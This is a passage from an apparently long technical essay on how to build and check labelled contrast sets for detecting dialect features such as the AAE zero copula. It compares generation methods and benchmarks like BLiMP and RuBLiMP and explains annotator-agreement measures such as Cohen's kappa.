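Some sentences contain more than one feature. De Timmerman and colleagues illustrate habitual "be" with "She be telling people she eight", which also has a zero copula in "she eight". This is harmless if each sentence is labeled for only one feature, but it becomes a problem when researchers reuse examples of one feature as negatives for another. Demszky and colleagues reused examples this way to get more training data, and they checked by hand for sentences that contained both features.

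The "five dollar" sentences need the same check. One AAE feature that Masis and colleagues cover is a missing plural "-s", as in "four or five month", so "He on five dollar" could be an example of that as well as of the zero copula. The safest practice is to label each feature separately and leave the label blank for any feature nobody has checked.

### What one wrong label does

At 30 to 60 seconds per seed, the 135 seeds would take only about 70 minutes to two and a quarter hours and produce 810 labelled sentences. The weakness is that the first author did all the filtering, and Masis and colleagues report no figure for agreement with a second labeller. Two of the co-authors are linguists, but the paper doesn't mention either of them checking the labels.

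Experts also make labelling mistakes. Demszky and colleagues inspected their detectors' apparent errors on a corpus that the linguist Claudia Lange had labelled, and found a few errors in her labels. Some of the apparent false positives, especially for "only", were correct detections.

If the labeller had marked "on the five dollar" as positive by mistake, a flawless detector would score five out of six on this set, or 83 percent. It would score zero if it had to get all six right to earn any credit. Across the 30 sentences for one feature, the same mistake would lower its score to 97 percent if each sentence were scored separately, and to 80 percent if only complete sets earned credit.

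Wrong labels also make good and mediocre detectors look more alike. Let *a* be a detector's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the expected score is:

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

With one label in six wrong, a detector that is right 90 percent of the time scores about 77 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 70 percent. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to less than seven. If a detector makes the same mistake as the labeller, the ranking can reverse. On the single set above, that detector could score six out of six, higher than the flawless detector.

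A wrong label harms training because the sentences are so similar. Suppose "on the five dollar" is wrongly labeled positive while "on the other five dollar" is still labeled negative. The two differ only in the word "other", so a classifier can fit both labels only by giving weight to that word, which has nothing to do with the copula.

The training method makes this worse. Masis and colleagues train with cross-entropy, a measure of error under which each sentence pulls on the classifier's score in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for all 30 sentences, the 29 correctly labelled sentences each have a gap of 0.01, for a total of 0.29. The wrongly labelled one has a gap of 0.99, more than three times that total. The classifier also goes through the data 500 times, so it has many chances to memorise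 the mistake.

One wrong label would matter far less among the 9,392 corpus utterances that Demszky and colleagues used for training. Masis and colleagues report no experiment with deliberately wrong labels, so we don't know how much a wrong label would harm a finished CGEdit detector.

### What to record

The published example gives each sentence a 1 or a 0 and nothing else. A more useful record would also contain the definition, the variety, the reason and the labeller. Here is how two of the candidates might look:

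| Field | Accepted candidate | Dropped candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | He was on the five dollar | He the five dollar |
| Feature definition | Noun phrase directly followed by a predicate, no copula; "-ing" verbs count | Same |
| Variety | AAE | AAE |
| Decision | Negative | Dropped |
| Reason | "was" stands between "He" and "on" | Missing word could be "is", "on" or "owes" |
| Labeller | Initials and date | Initials and date |

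The definition lets someone else revise the labels without starting again. A researcher who doesn't count "-ing" verbs would know to relabel "He beating on the five dollar" as a negative. The variety of English matters because the rules differ between varieties. Rickford and colleagues note that white vernacular speakers in places as far apart as Mississippi and New York sometimes omit "are" but rarely or never omit "is". "He on the five dollar" would therefore be a poor seed for a study of their speech.

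A quotation is often enough to explain a label. De Timmerman and colleagues required models to answer yes or no and quote the words that supported the answer. By checking the quotations, they found that only about 4 percent of those behind false alarms failed to match the transcript, so the models had almost always misjudged real speech rather than invented evidence. A human labeller's reasons would also help to separate a slip from a disagreement about the definition.

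Dropped candidates belong in the file too. If one labeller drops "He and five on the dollar" and another marks it negative, readers can't see that disagreement in a file that contains only the accepted sentences.

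## Other ways to make the contrasting sentences

Most alternatives to CGEdit start with a label, and then a person or program writes a sentence to fit it. This avoids most of the sorting, but it usually requires something CGEdit doesn't need, such as a parser, a grammatically annotated vocabulary, or an expert with time to write the sentences.

| Method | Control over what changes | What it needs | Naturalness | Label known in advance |
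|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping n-grams | Little | Transcripts and a few seeds | Mixed | No |
| Writing by hand | Full | Someone who knows the variety | Good | Yes |
| Inverting phrases | Over word order only | Parsed or tagged text | Broken on purpose | Only as "altered" |
| Editing a parse | Good, where a rule exists | A detailed computer grammar | Mostly good | Yes for grammar, less reliably for meaning |
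| Filling templates | Good | A script and an annotated vocabulary | Grammatical but often odd | Yes, if the template is right |
| Editing corpus sentences | Good | A parser or parsed text | Good before the edit | Yes, if the language has the rule |
| Prompting a language model | Depends on the prompt | A model that knows the variety | Usually fluent | Only as requested |

### Writing both sentences by hand

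Demszky and colleagues wrote pairs for 22 features of Indian English. For each pair, they made up a short sentence with the feature, then edited it to remove the feature, making sure the result was acceptable in standard American and British English. For example, they changed "I was there yesterday only" to "I was there just yesterday". CGEdit could make the same change in one swap only if "there just yesterday" were one of the most frequent matches in the corpus, which is unlikely.

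A feature can occur in more than one place in a sentence. "A recipe is a simple thing" has two articles, so a speaker of Indian English could leave out the first, the second or both. Demszky and colleagues included all three versions as positives, with the full sentence as the one negative. A single CGEdit swap could not remove both articles, because they are too far apart for a 3-gram to cover.

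For the ten features that Lange had labelled in the corpus, the pairs came to only 113 sentences, or about eleven per feature. Reusing sentences across features gave each feature all 113 for training. It probably also keeps a detector from relying on signs of Indian English in general. If every negative for a missing article were standard English, a detector could separate the labels by recognising Indian English. That method fails on "I was there yesterday only", a negative that is Indian English but has no missing article.

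Demszky and colleagues report no agreement figure for the pairs. The agreement of 0.79 mentioned earlier (Cohen's kappa) is for a tenth of the 367 corpus examples they labelled. Agreement on the pairs would probably be higher, because real speech is harder to label than a sentence you have just written to show a feature.

They then trained one BERT detector on the pairs and another on 9,392 utterances from Lange's transcripts, and tested both on 9,667 other utterances. The detector trained on the pairs did slightly better, with an average ROC-AUC over the ten features of 0.848, compared with 0.842 for the other. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. When they cut the corpus training set to match the pairs' numbers of positives and negatives, the corpus-trained detector's score fell to 0.790.

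The pairs did much worse on average precision, at 0.269 against 0.392. Average precision is high only if most of the utterances a detector ranks highest contain the feature. When a feature is rare, a detector can score well on ROC-AUC and badly on average precision, and Lange marked only 71 missing copulas in 19,059 utterances. Suppose 35 of the 9,667 test utterances have a missing copula, and a detector ranks all 35 above 90 percent of the other utterances but below the remaining tenth. Its ROC-AUC is 0.90, but 963 utterances without the feature rank above the first one that has it. Someone who reads down the ranking until they have found all 35 sees the feature in only 3.5 percent of the utterances they read.

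The averages don't show that pairs tended to work better for rare features. The corpus-trained detector had higher average precision on all six features that Lange had marked more than 180 times. The pairs did better on three of the four rarer features and came close on the fourth. For the missing copula, they scored 0.036 against 0.015. Both scores are poor, but the corpus-trained detector probably had only a few dozen positive examples to learn from.

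The same pattern appears when the detectors rank whole transcripts by the number of features per word, a measure that the common features dominate. The corpus-trained detector's ranking correlated better with Lange's labels (0.83) than the pair-trained detector's (0.70) or the one from simple search patterns (0.71).

Researchers still write pairs by hand for languages with few tools. For *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), three fluent speakers wrote 1,020 pairs based on grammar books, without language models, and at least two fluent speakers reviewed each pair. *BLiMP-RO* has about ten hand-written pairs per construction. A hand-written set covers only the variety of the language that its writers choose. The Irish pairs, for example, follow the official standard and leave out dialect-specific features.

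### Inverting phrases

Older work rearranges words to test whether a model is sensitive to their order. *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* (Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova, 2021) inverts 2-, 3- and 4-grams in English, Swedish and Russian sentences. Its method, NgramShift, changes an n-gram only if the words form a phrase, such as a preposition with its noun. For example, "He did not go to school yesterday" becomes "He did not go school to yesterday". CGEdit has no such restriction. In "He on the five dollar bill", it can replace the 3-gram "He on the", which is not a phrase.

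They also made two stronger versions, one that moves whole clauses and one that shuffles all the words. Moving a clause sometimes leaves the sentence grammatical, especially in Russian, where subject, verb and object can come in any order, so they wrote rules for each language to remove those sentences.

The researchers tested multilingual versions of BERT and of BART, a related model that learned to restore shuffled text. They built a tree linking the words of a sentence from each model's attention weights, which set how much one word's representation draws on another's. They scored the tree by how many words it linked to the right partner. Inverting a phrase barely changed the score. For one Swedish sentence it was 0.86 both before and after, but in their example of full shuffling it fell by 0.33.

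A tree that links "to" with "school" is correct in either order, so a model that matches words by meaning keeps its score whether or not it detects the change. In a separate test, both models gave higher probabilities to sentences with an inverted phrase than to sentences with moved clauses or fully shuffled words.

In a related study published the same year, Alleman and colleagues swapped spans of words. According to Taktasheva and colleagues' summary, BERT became more sensitive to phrase structure from layer to layer.

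These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and later studies with similar models found larger effects. In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) flipped neighbouring characters or subtokens, shuffled random chunks, or shuffled everything, in more than 120 languages, and tested three multilingual models on eight tasks. Damage to local order, measured by how many pairs of adjacent characters survived, explained the drop in performance much better than how far the characters had moved. The one clear exception was PAWS-X, where the order of the whole sentence mattered. In this task, which is the most like a contrast set, a model must tell paraphrases from sentences that use nearly the same words but mean something else.

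Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word per sentence and had multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, fill it in. These are multilingual BERT's results for English:

| Change to the sentence | Hidden words recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9% |
| Content words change places | 12.3% |
| Each head swaps places with one of its dependents | 6.0% |
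| All words shuffled | 1.6% |

A head is the word that another word depends on, as "school" depends on "go". Swapping heads with dependents lowered accuracy by 46 to 77 percent of its original value across five languages and both models. Word endings did not make up for the lost order. Russian marks subjects and objects with case endings, yet multilingual BERT's accuracy on Russian fell from 27.6 percent to 0.8 percent after full shuffling.

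The result does not contradict NgramShift, because recovering a hidden word requires more information from the context than linking two visible ones. Feldman and colleagues point out that their edits reorder a sentence and also make it less well formed, so the drop reflects both changes.

None of these edits can be used to label a sentence for a particular feature. The altered sentence "Go school to" contains no construction that a linguist would look for in a corpus. More haphazard edits, such as shuffling n-grams or making random insertions and deletions, have the same limitation and serve mostly as baselines.

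### Editing a parse

A program that knows the structure of a sentence can change one construction and leave the rest intact. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, built contrast sets this way. LIT takes four steps:

1. Parse the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed computer grammar of English. The result includes a representation of the sentence's meaning.
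2. Apply a rule that changes this representation in one respect, such as tense.
3. Generate the sentences that the grammar allows for the new representation.
4. Keep the one that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, finds most probable.

For "Alice saw Bob", one rule adds a "be" to the representation, connects it to Alice and makes it the main verb. The grammar can then produce "It is Alice who saw Bob". Other rules cover questions, modal verbs such as "may", negation, passives and swaps of subject and object.

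The third step filters out ungrammatical results. If a rule produces a representation that would come out as "Alice may will see Bob", the generator returns nothing. Sentences that pass the filter may still sound unnatural, and Li and colleagues mention passives as a particular problem.

LIT has two drawbacks for dialect features. It changed only 19.7 percent of the sentence pairs in SNLI and 21.0 percent of those in MNLI, a similar collection. Its filter would also probably reject sentences with the zero copula, such as "He on the five dollar bill", because a grammar of standard English would probably not generate them unless someone added the rules of AAE.

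The labels are also less certain than the grammar. SNLI and MNLI label a pair "neutral" if the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. LIT assigns the new label by rule. For example, if it adds "may" to the first sentence of a contradictory pair, it relabels the pair neutral.

Three experts examined 100 changed pairs and agreed with 79 percent of the labels. Agreement was 92 percent where the edit was supposed to keep the label and 76 percent where it was supposed to change it. One exception to the rules is the pair "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", which the rule for mixed tenses labels neutral although the sentences contradict each other.

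A version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got only 5.4 percent of the MNLI pairs right when LIT had put the first sentence in the future tense and the second in the past. After training on LIT's examples, it got 99.1 percent right. But the experts rejected about a quarter of the labels that LIT's rules had changed, so a nearly perfect score suggests that the model learned the rules, including the cases where they are wrong.

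### Templates and treebanks

Warstadt and colleagues needed thousands of pairs for BLiMP, so they wrote templates to generate them. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, and each paradigm tests one contrast. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Every entry has notes on its grammar and meaning, so the script can choose a verb and then find a subject and object to suit it. The two sentences in a pair differ in at most one vocabulary item, as in "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over".

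Both sentences must also have the same number of vocabulary items, because the probability that a model gives a sentence depends partly on its length. This rule excludes the zero copula, since "He is on the five dollar bill" is one word longer than "He on the five dollar bill". For the same reason, Warstadt and colleagues could include only special cases of ellipsis, the omission of words. Without the rule, a template for the zero copula would be easy to write, but comparing the probabilities would require correcting for length.

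To find contrasts that don't hold, Warstadt and colleagues showed people five pairs from each paradigm. They kept a paradigm only if most people agreed with the label on at least four of the five, and they rejected two. This filter works on whole paradigms and leaves the other 995 pairs unread. It is also fairly lenient. Suppose that one pair in five is bad. The chance that a random sample of five contains at most one bad pair is

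$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.74$$

so such a paradigm would pass about three times out of four.

Templates can also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences of a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes *BLiMP* on this point, describing many of its sentences as implausible in meaning and low in structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues' argument is reasonable for comparing probabilities, but it helps less if the sentences are to train a detector for real speech, which needs examples that resemble what people say.

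Starting from real sentences avoids much of the oddness. For *RuBLiMP*, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) took Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and books and parsed them. Three native speakers on the team then wrote rules that each introduce one error, for example by changing a word's ending or moving a word into a different phrase. The benchmark has 45 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with about 86,500 different words. CLAMS, an earlier benchmark built from templates, has about 40,000 Russian sentences but only 126 different words.

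A real sentence may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model could assign it a higher probability from memory. The researchers therefore dropped a pair if any of 25 models appeared to have been trained on the correct sentence. They tested for this using the least probable words in the sentence, because a sentence from the training data tends to contain fewer words to which the model assigns a very low probability.

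This filter doesn't check that the edited sentence is wrong. To check that, the team reviewed one another's rules and had linguistics students judge a sample of the pairs. In the sample, 94.35 percent showed a clear contrast. If the sample is representative, about 2,500 of the 45,000 pairs lack a clear contrast. In *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) also edit real sentences. They use fourteen functions to insert common writing errors into correct Danish, and check the results by hand and automatically.

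*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 101 languages. It tests only subject-verb agreement, as in the pair "The boy walks" and "The boy walk". The sentences come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked or checked. A program finds a subject and its verb, looks up a form of the verb with a different number, person or gender, and swaps it in. This produced 128,321 pairs.

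The danger is that the new form may be just as correct as the old one. In Turkish, a verb after a plural subject can be plural but is more often singular. A model that prefers the singular would lose a point for knowing Turkish. To prevent this, Jumelet and colleagues count how often subjects and verbs match in the treebank, separately for each word order:

$$P_{\text{agr}} = P(\text{verb is plural} \mid \text{subject is plural},\ \text{word order})$$

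For plural subjects that come before the verb, the share is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. The researchers discard a case if a statistical test shows that its share is below 0.9, count agreement as certain if the test shows that the share is above 0.9, and keep the rest as uncertain.

Small treebanks leave many cases uncertain. Even if every verb agrees with its subject, the test needs at least 22 examples to reach the researchers' significance level of 0.1, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. Their correction for multiple tests raises this minimum. In 14 of the 101 languages, no case of agreement counted as certain. With so many languages, people could only spot-check the pairs.

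A check like this would be useful for dialects. One of the CORAAL utterances quoted earlier contains "she call your name", with no "-s" on the verb. If the test were run on a parsed corpus of AAE, it might well show that the "-s" is optional and discard the pair, whereas a rule from mainstream English would count the sentence as an error. MultiBLiMP leaves out treebanks of spoken language, so it would need different data for this.

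### Sentences written by language models

A language model can write contrasting sentences without a template or a parser. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each of 1,500 SNLI examples in two ways, telling it to make the smallest change that would give the pair a new label. Generating the 3,000 new examples took 90 minutes. Lin says one of Gardner and colleagues' hand-made sets took about three minutes per example, so 3,000 would take 150 hours at that rate. Lin also objects that LIT depends on a grammar that took more than 20 years to build and covers only English.

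Lin read a random tenth of the results and judged them good enough to skip an automatic check of the rest, but did not report how many labels were wrong. A small classifier scored 89.0 percent on the ordinary SNLI test and 83.2 percent on the new set. Some of that drop could come from wrong labels.

The bigger problem for grammar is that the prompts specified the new label but not the kind of edit. The model could create a contradiction with a negation, a different tense or a phrase like "fewer than four". Lin acknowledges that the set does not record which kind of edit the model made. A prompt for the zero copula would have to name and define the feature.

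People were more involved in making the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL. According to Jumelet and colleagues, its developers wrote ten pairs by hand for each paradigm, had ChatGPT write 90 more, and then checked those by hand.

In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained small models on 96 artificial languages to find out which kinds of grammar models learn easily. To make test pairs, they used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only to write English sentences that fit a template. A program reduced each sentence to its basic meaning, a computer grammar expressed that meaning in the artificial language, and a rule made one part of the result ungrammatical. In one of the languages, "He likes readingca bookob" is correct, while "He likes readsca bookob" is wrong because its second verb has the ending used in main clauses.

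The researchers filtered out invalid items and kept 100 pairs for each of 34 phenomena in every language. Because a computer grammar defines each language completely, a parser can check whether a "bad" sentence has another grammatical reading. Some do, and Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld report how often. No natural language has such a complete grammar, and Tang and Qu note that both templates and generators produce pairs whose intended contrast native speakers don't perceive.

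Prompting a model is riskier for a dialect than for a standard language. The model may use too few of the dialect's features, as De Timmerman and colleagues found for AAE. It might also make mistakes that only someone who knows the variety would notice, such as writing "I your puppet", or using "I be sayin' hello" to describe a greeting in progress.

### Choosing a method

For one or a few dialect features, it makes sense to start by writing pairs by hand. Five pairs take little time, and the writer can make sure the negatives include "He is on the five dollar bill". But writers include only the contexts they think of. CGEdit helps because its phrases come from real speech. A sensible combination is to write one close negative for each seed by hand and take the other sentences from the swaps.

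If a feature is common and someone has already labelled thousands of utterances, those utterances may be better training data than any set of pairs. Labelled utterances were better for the six most common features in Lange's transcripts, but few dialects have a corpus like that.

Templates are better for comparing a model's probabilities over thousands of pairs, because a script can match the sentences for length and vocabulary. Treebanks are better if the sentences should look like real text or the comparison covers many languages, as long as the contrast is in the word endings. Editing a parse is worth the effort for changes that affect a whole English sentence, such as making it passive. Inverting phrases is useful only for questions about word order.

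A language model is probably the quickest way to make the sentences in a standard language, provided that the prompt names the feature and someone reads every sentence. It saves little time on a small set, because reading five model-written sentences carefully would take about as long as labelling CGEdit's candidates for one seed.

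## Checking the labels with several human judges

One person labelled all the CGEdit sets, so nobody knows how many of those labels another linguist would have changed. A second labeller could go through the 135 seeds in another hour or two. Benchmarks of minimal pairs often use more judges. Anyone recruiting judges has to decide what to ask them, who can answer, how many answers to collect for each item and what to do when the answers differ.

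### What to ask, and whom

Judges need a definition of a feature to check whether it is present. A judge who has read that a zero copula is a noun phrase directly followed by a predicate can label "He on the last five" without speaking AAE. An AAE speaker who hasn't read the definition can't know whether "They askin for help" counts, because that depends on how the definition treats "-ing" verbs.

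Checking whether a sentence is acceptable takes a speaker's intuition. An outsider can learn Pullum's ten conditions on dropping the copula, but only speakers can tell whether the conditions are right. Checking labels for habitual "be" takes both learned rules and intuition, because the definition mentions recurring events and it may take a speaker to recognise one.

Linguists usually collect acceptability judgments by showing people one sentence at a time, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* points out. BLiMP and most of its successors instead use forced choice, in which the judge sees both sentences of a pair and picks one. This is quick, but the judge has to pick even when both sentences are fine.

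*BLiMP-RO* includes 20 items in which both Romanian sentences are grammatical and one merely sounds more natural, for example because it leaves out an unnecessary subject pronoun. Native speakers chose the expected sentence 97.1 percent of the time in these items, compared with 96 percent when the other sentence was ungrammatical. Near-unanimous preference for one sentence therefore doesn't show that the other is unacceptable.

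Ratings avoid this problem, because a judge can give both sentences a high score. For the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL, native speakers rated single sentences on a 7-point scale, and nobody saw both sentences of a pair. Tang and Qu report a median of 20 ratings for each acceptable sentence and 10 for each unacceptable one. But some judges are stricter than others, so researchers have to adjust for each judge's habits before comparing scores.

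A researcher can also ask whether a pair is well made. For RuBLiMP, Taktasheva and colleagues gave 20 linguistics students each pair together with the name of the contrast it was supposed to isolate. The students answered "no" if both sentences were grammatical, if the edit changed more than one thing or if the pair was implausible, and "N/A" if the original sentence was already wrong. Separately, 144 crowd workers did a forced-choice task on a sample of the same size. On some contrasts the results were very different:

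| Contrast in RuBLiMP | Pairs the students accepted as well made | Pairs on which the crowd chose the intended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" replaced by "ever" and similar words | 80% | 100% |
| Animate object replaced by an inanimate one | 82% | 100% |
| Wrong case after a noun formed from a verb | 78% | 96% |

This is likely because a badly made pair can still have one obviously better sentence. If an edit accidentally breaks two rules, the damaged sentence is even easier to reject, so forced choice can confirm which sentence is better without confirming that it is better for the intended reason.

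Crowd workers are cheap and easy to find, but researchers know little about them. Warstadt and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk and accepted people in the United States who said they were native English speakers. They added an attention check and a hidden field to catch bots. They paid 25 cents for five answers, so their 6,700 judgments cost about $335 before fees.

Students spend more time on the task and can be trained. For *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) hired twelve students who were native speakers of Quebec French, each for up to 20 hours. After the students judged 15 practice pairs, the researchers told them which phenomena to be careful with. Such advice reduces careless mistakes, but it may also teach the students the rules their intuitions are supposed to test.

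### Agreement about whether a feature is present

Suppose two people independently label 100 utterances from a conversation for the zero copula:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: absent | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 92 of the 100 utterances, but in 90 of those neither found a zero copula. They agree on only two of the ten utterances in which at least one of them found one.

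Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of agreement, and let $p_e$ be the share expected if both people assigned their labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here both labellers mark 6 percent of the utterances as positive and 94 percent as negative, so

$$p_e = 0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.94 \approx 0.887$$

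$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

Now suppose the two judges agree on 46 positives and 46 negatives and disagree on the same eight utterances. Raw agreement is still 92 percent, but chance agreement falls to 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.84.

Most features are rare in real speech, so the correction for chance makes a large difference. Demszky and colleagues counted 253 instances of 18 features in 367 examples, so about 96 percent of the possible labels are negative. Someone who marked every feature absent without reading the examples would agree with them about 96 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero. Their kappa of 0.79 is therefore much better evidence of reliable labels than a raw agreement of 96 percent would be.

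A finished CGEdit set is half positive and half negative, so raw agreement would be less misleading than on an unbalanced set. But the first labeller has already removed the ambiguous candidates, which makes agreement easier. A second labeller should get the original list, including the rejects, and label each candidate "positive", "negative" or "drop". Kappa works the same way with three labels.

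When two labellers disagree about whether a feature is present, discussing the case is better than bringing in a third person and taking a vote. If one accepts "They askin for help" and the other doesn't, the definition is unclear, and a vote would settle that sentence without clarifying the definition. Demszky and Sharma labelled their corpus examples by consensus.

### Support and split-half reliability

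For forced choice, the basic measure is support, the share of judges who choose the sentence labeled acceptable in the benchmark. If nine of twelve judges choose it, support is 0.75. Tang and Qu treat a pair's label as unsupported if support is 0.5 or less, which includes ties.

Tang and Qu adapt the idea to BLiMP-NL's ratings by comparing each rating of the acceptable sentence with each rating of the unacceptable one. Support is then the share of comparisons in which the acceptable sentence scores higher. For example, if the acceptable sentence has ratings of 7, 6 and 4 and the unacceptable one has 5 and 2, the acceptable sentence is rated higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so support is 0.83. Before comparing ratings, they adjust each person's ratings for how strict that person is and how much of the scale they use.

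A small panel gives only a rough estimate of the share of speakers who prefer the intended sentence. If 75 percent of all speakers would choose it, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with twelve judges and about 6 points with fifty. The majority of a small panel can also differ from the majority of speakers. If 70 percent of speakers prefer the intended sentence, a majority of three judges will choose it 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent and a majority of 21 about 97 percent.

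Split-half reliability measures whether a different group of judges would rank the pairs in the same order. A researcher divides the judges at random into two halves, calculates each pair's support in both halves and correlates the results. Here is an invented example with twelve judges:

| Pair | Votes in one half | Votes in the other half | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
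| B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.92 |
| C | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| D | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.42 |

The two halves rank the four pairs in the same order except that A and B are swapped. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 0.8, whereas identical rankings would give 1.

Tang and Qu found split-half reliabilities of only 0.537 for BLiMP and 0.454 for QFrBLiMP. Half a panel is noisier than a whole one, and the standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula) raises the figures to roughly 0.70 and 0.62. The values are also low because most pairs in both benchmarks have very high support, so one stray vote can move a pair far up or down the ranking. These panels can separate clear pairs from doubtful ones, but a difference between 0.85 and 0.95 in support means little.

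### What the panels found

Someya and Oseki (2023), in *JBLiMP*, took their Japanese pairs from articles in theoretical linguistics and removed every pair on which the majority of judges disagreed with the published judgment. The table sets their result beside those of the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | About 20 per pair | Five pairs from each paradigm | Majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs |
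| RuBLiMP | 20 students in all | 2,350 pairs | 94.35% of pairs well made |
| JBLiMP | A majority vote | All 367 pairs | 331 pairs kept |
| BLiMP-NL | About 20 and 10 ratings per sentence | 756 pairs | Ratings kept separate from the labels |
| QFrBLiMP | 12 per pair | All 1,761 pairs | 86.31% average agreement with the majority |
| BLiMP-RO | 50 to 56 per item | All 528 initial items | 96% of answers matched the label |
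| MultiBLiMP | None | None | None |

BLiMP's 96.4 percent agreement is a share of pairs, while BLiMP-RO's 96 percent is a share of individual answers. Counted by individual answers, BLiMP's agreement was 88.6 percent, so the Romanian speakers agreed with the labels more than the American crowd workers did. That could be because linguists wrote the Romanian sentences by hand, whereas BLiMP's templates sometimes produce odd ones.

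QFrBLiMP's 86.31 percent is the average share of judges who side with the majority, whichever sentence the majority chose. If twelve judges picked sentences at random, about 61 percent would still be in the majority on average. The score of 69.84 percent for sentences that end in a preposition without its object is therefore much closer to guessing than it looks. Judges agreed far more on the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er", at 96.08 percent.

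It is less clear how often the twelve judges rejected QFrBLiMP's labels. Beauchemin and colleagues report the majority's accuracy for each phenomenon, which implies about 196 rejected labels, or 11 percent. Tang and Qu count only 112 in 1,693 pairs, or 6.6 percent. Their version of the data had 1,711 pairs, 50 fewer, but this can't fully explain a difference of 84 rejected labels. They also had to drop 18 pairs whose two sentences were identical in the released files, and to correct two columns in which the good and bad sentences were swapped. Without that correction, the average support would have been 0.14 instead of 0.86.

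For BLiMP, Tang and Qu count 19 unsupported labels in 348 pairs, or 5.5 percent, while the original paper implies 3.6 percent. They count ties as failures, which explains some of the difference. Their file also has 70 paradigm labels, while the published benchmark has 67, so it probably includes paradigms that Warstadt and colleagues rejected.

The human check removed 36 pairs from JBLiMP, or 9.8 percent, even though the labels came from professional linguists. The best-known test of linguists' judgments in English is by Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013). They took a random sample of examples published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010 and tested them on 936 people without linguistic training. The participants' judgments agreed with about 95 percent of the published contrasts, with a margin of error of just over five points. JBLiMP's rate is somewhat worse, but the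 two studies used different languages, examples and tests. Published judgments are mostly reliable in both cases, but a benchmark that copied them unchecked would still have some wrong labels.

BLiMP-RO's first round was unusually thorough, with 260 participants giving more than 25,000 answers on pairs with one ungrammatical sentence. The majority agreed with the label on 487 of 488 items. The exception involved the marking of direct objects, where the linguists had described the sentence labeled as worse as degraded rather than ungrammatical. Two people judging the same item gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time.

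The Romanian team checked another 6,000 pairs with only two or three people per pair. Each person could mark the intended sentence, both sentences or neither as correct. The team kept only the 5,942 pairs with perfect agreement in the benchmark. Deleting every disputed pair is a safe way to get clear labels, but it also guarantees perfect human agreement on the remaining pairs.

MultiBLiMP had no comparable human validation, which is understandable because it covers 101 languages. For instance, no native speakers judged its 2,056 Romanian pairs. Its statistical check can show that a verb usually agrees with its subject in a treebank, but not that speakers reject the edited sentence.

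### What disagreement means

Most of the rejected labels must come from pairs that divided or misled the judges, not from careless answers. If every crowd worker independently had an 88.6 percent chance of choosing the intended sentence in every BLiMP pair, a panel of 20 would fail to give that sentence a majority in about 2 of every 100,000 pairs. The actual rate was 3.6 percent.

BLiMP-RO's linguists removed 13 items they later judged faulty, for reasons such as a second agreement error in one sentence. Other pairs may follow the intended rule but be too hard to read. One BLiMP pair contrasts "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" with "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". Individual judges agreed with the labels for this type of sentence only 61 percent of the time. The type still passed because a majority of judges preferred the intended sentence in at least four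 of the five pairs.

In other cases both sentences are more or less acceptable. A QFrBLiMP pair about most of Pierre's friends organising a party differs only in whether the verb is plural ("organisent") or singular ("organise"). The twelve judges split evenly, much as English speakers might over "the majority of his friends are" and "the majority of his friends is". Deleting the pair from a test of clear errors would be reasonable, but the even split is useful information about French.

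The official norm can also differ from what people say. QFrBLiMP takes its labels from a guide by the Quebec government's language office. The guide rejects some uses of "incluant" ("including") and many borrowings from English. Judges who choose the "wrong" sentence in such a pair may be accurately reporting their own French. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that the guide's preferences can be subjective.

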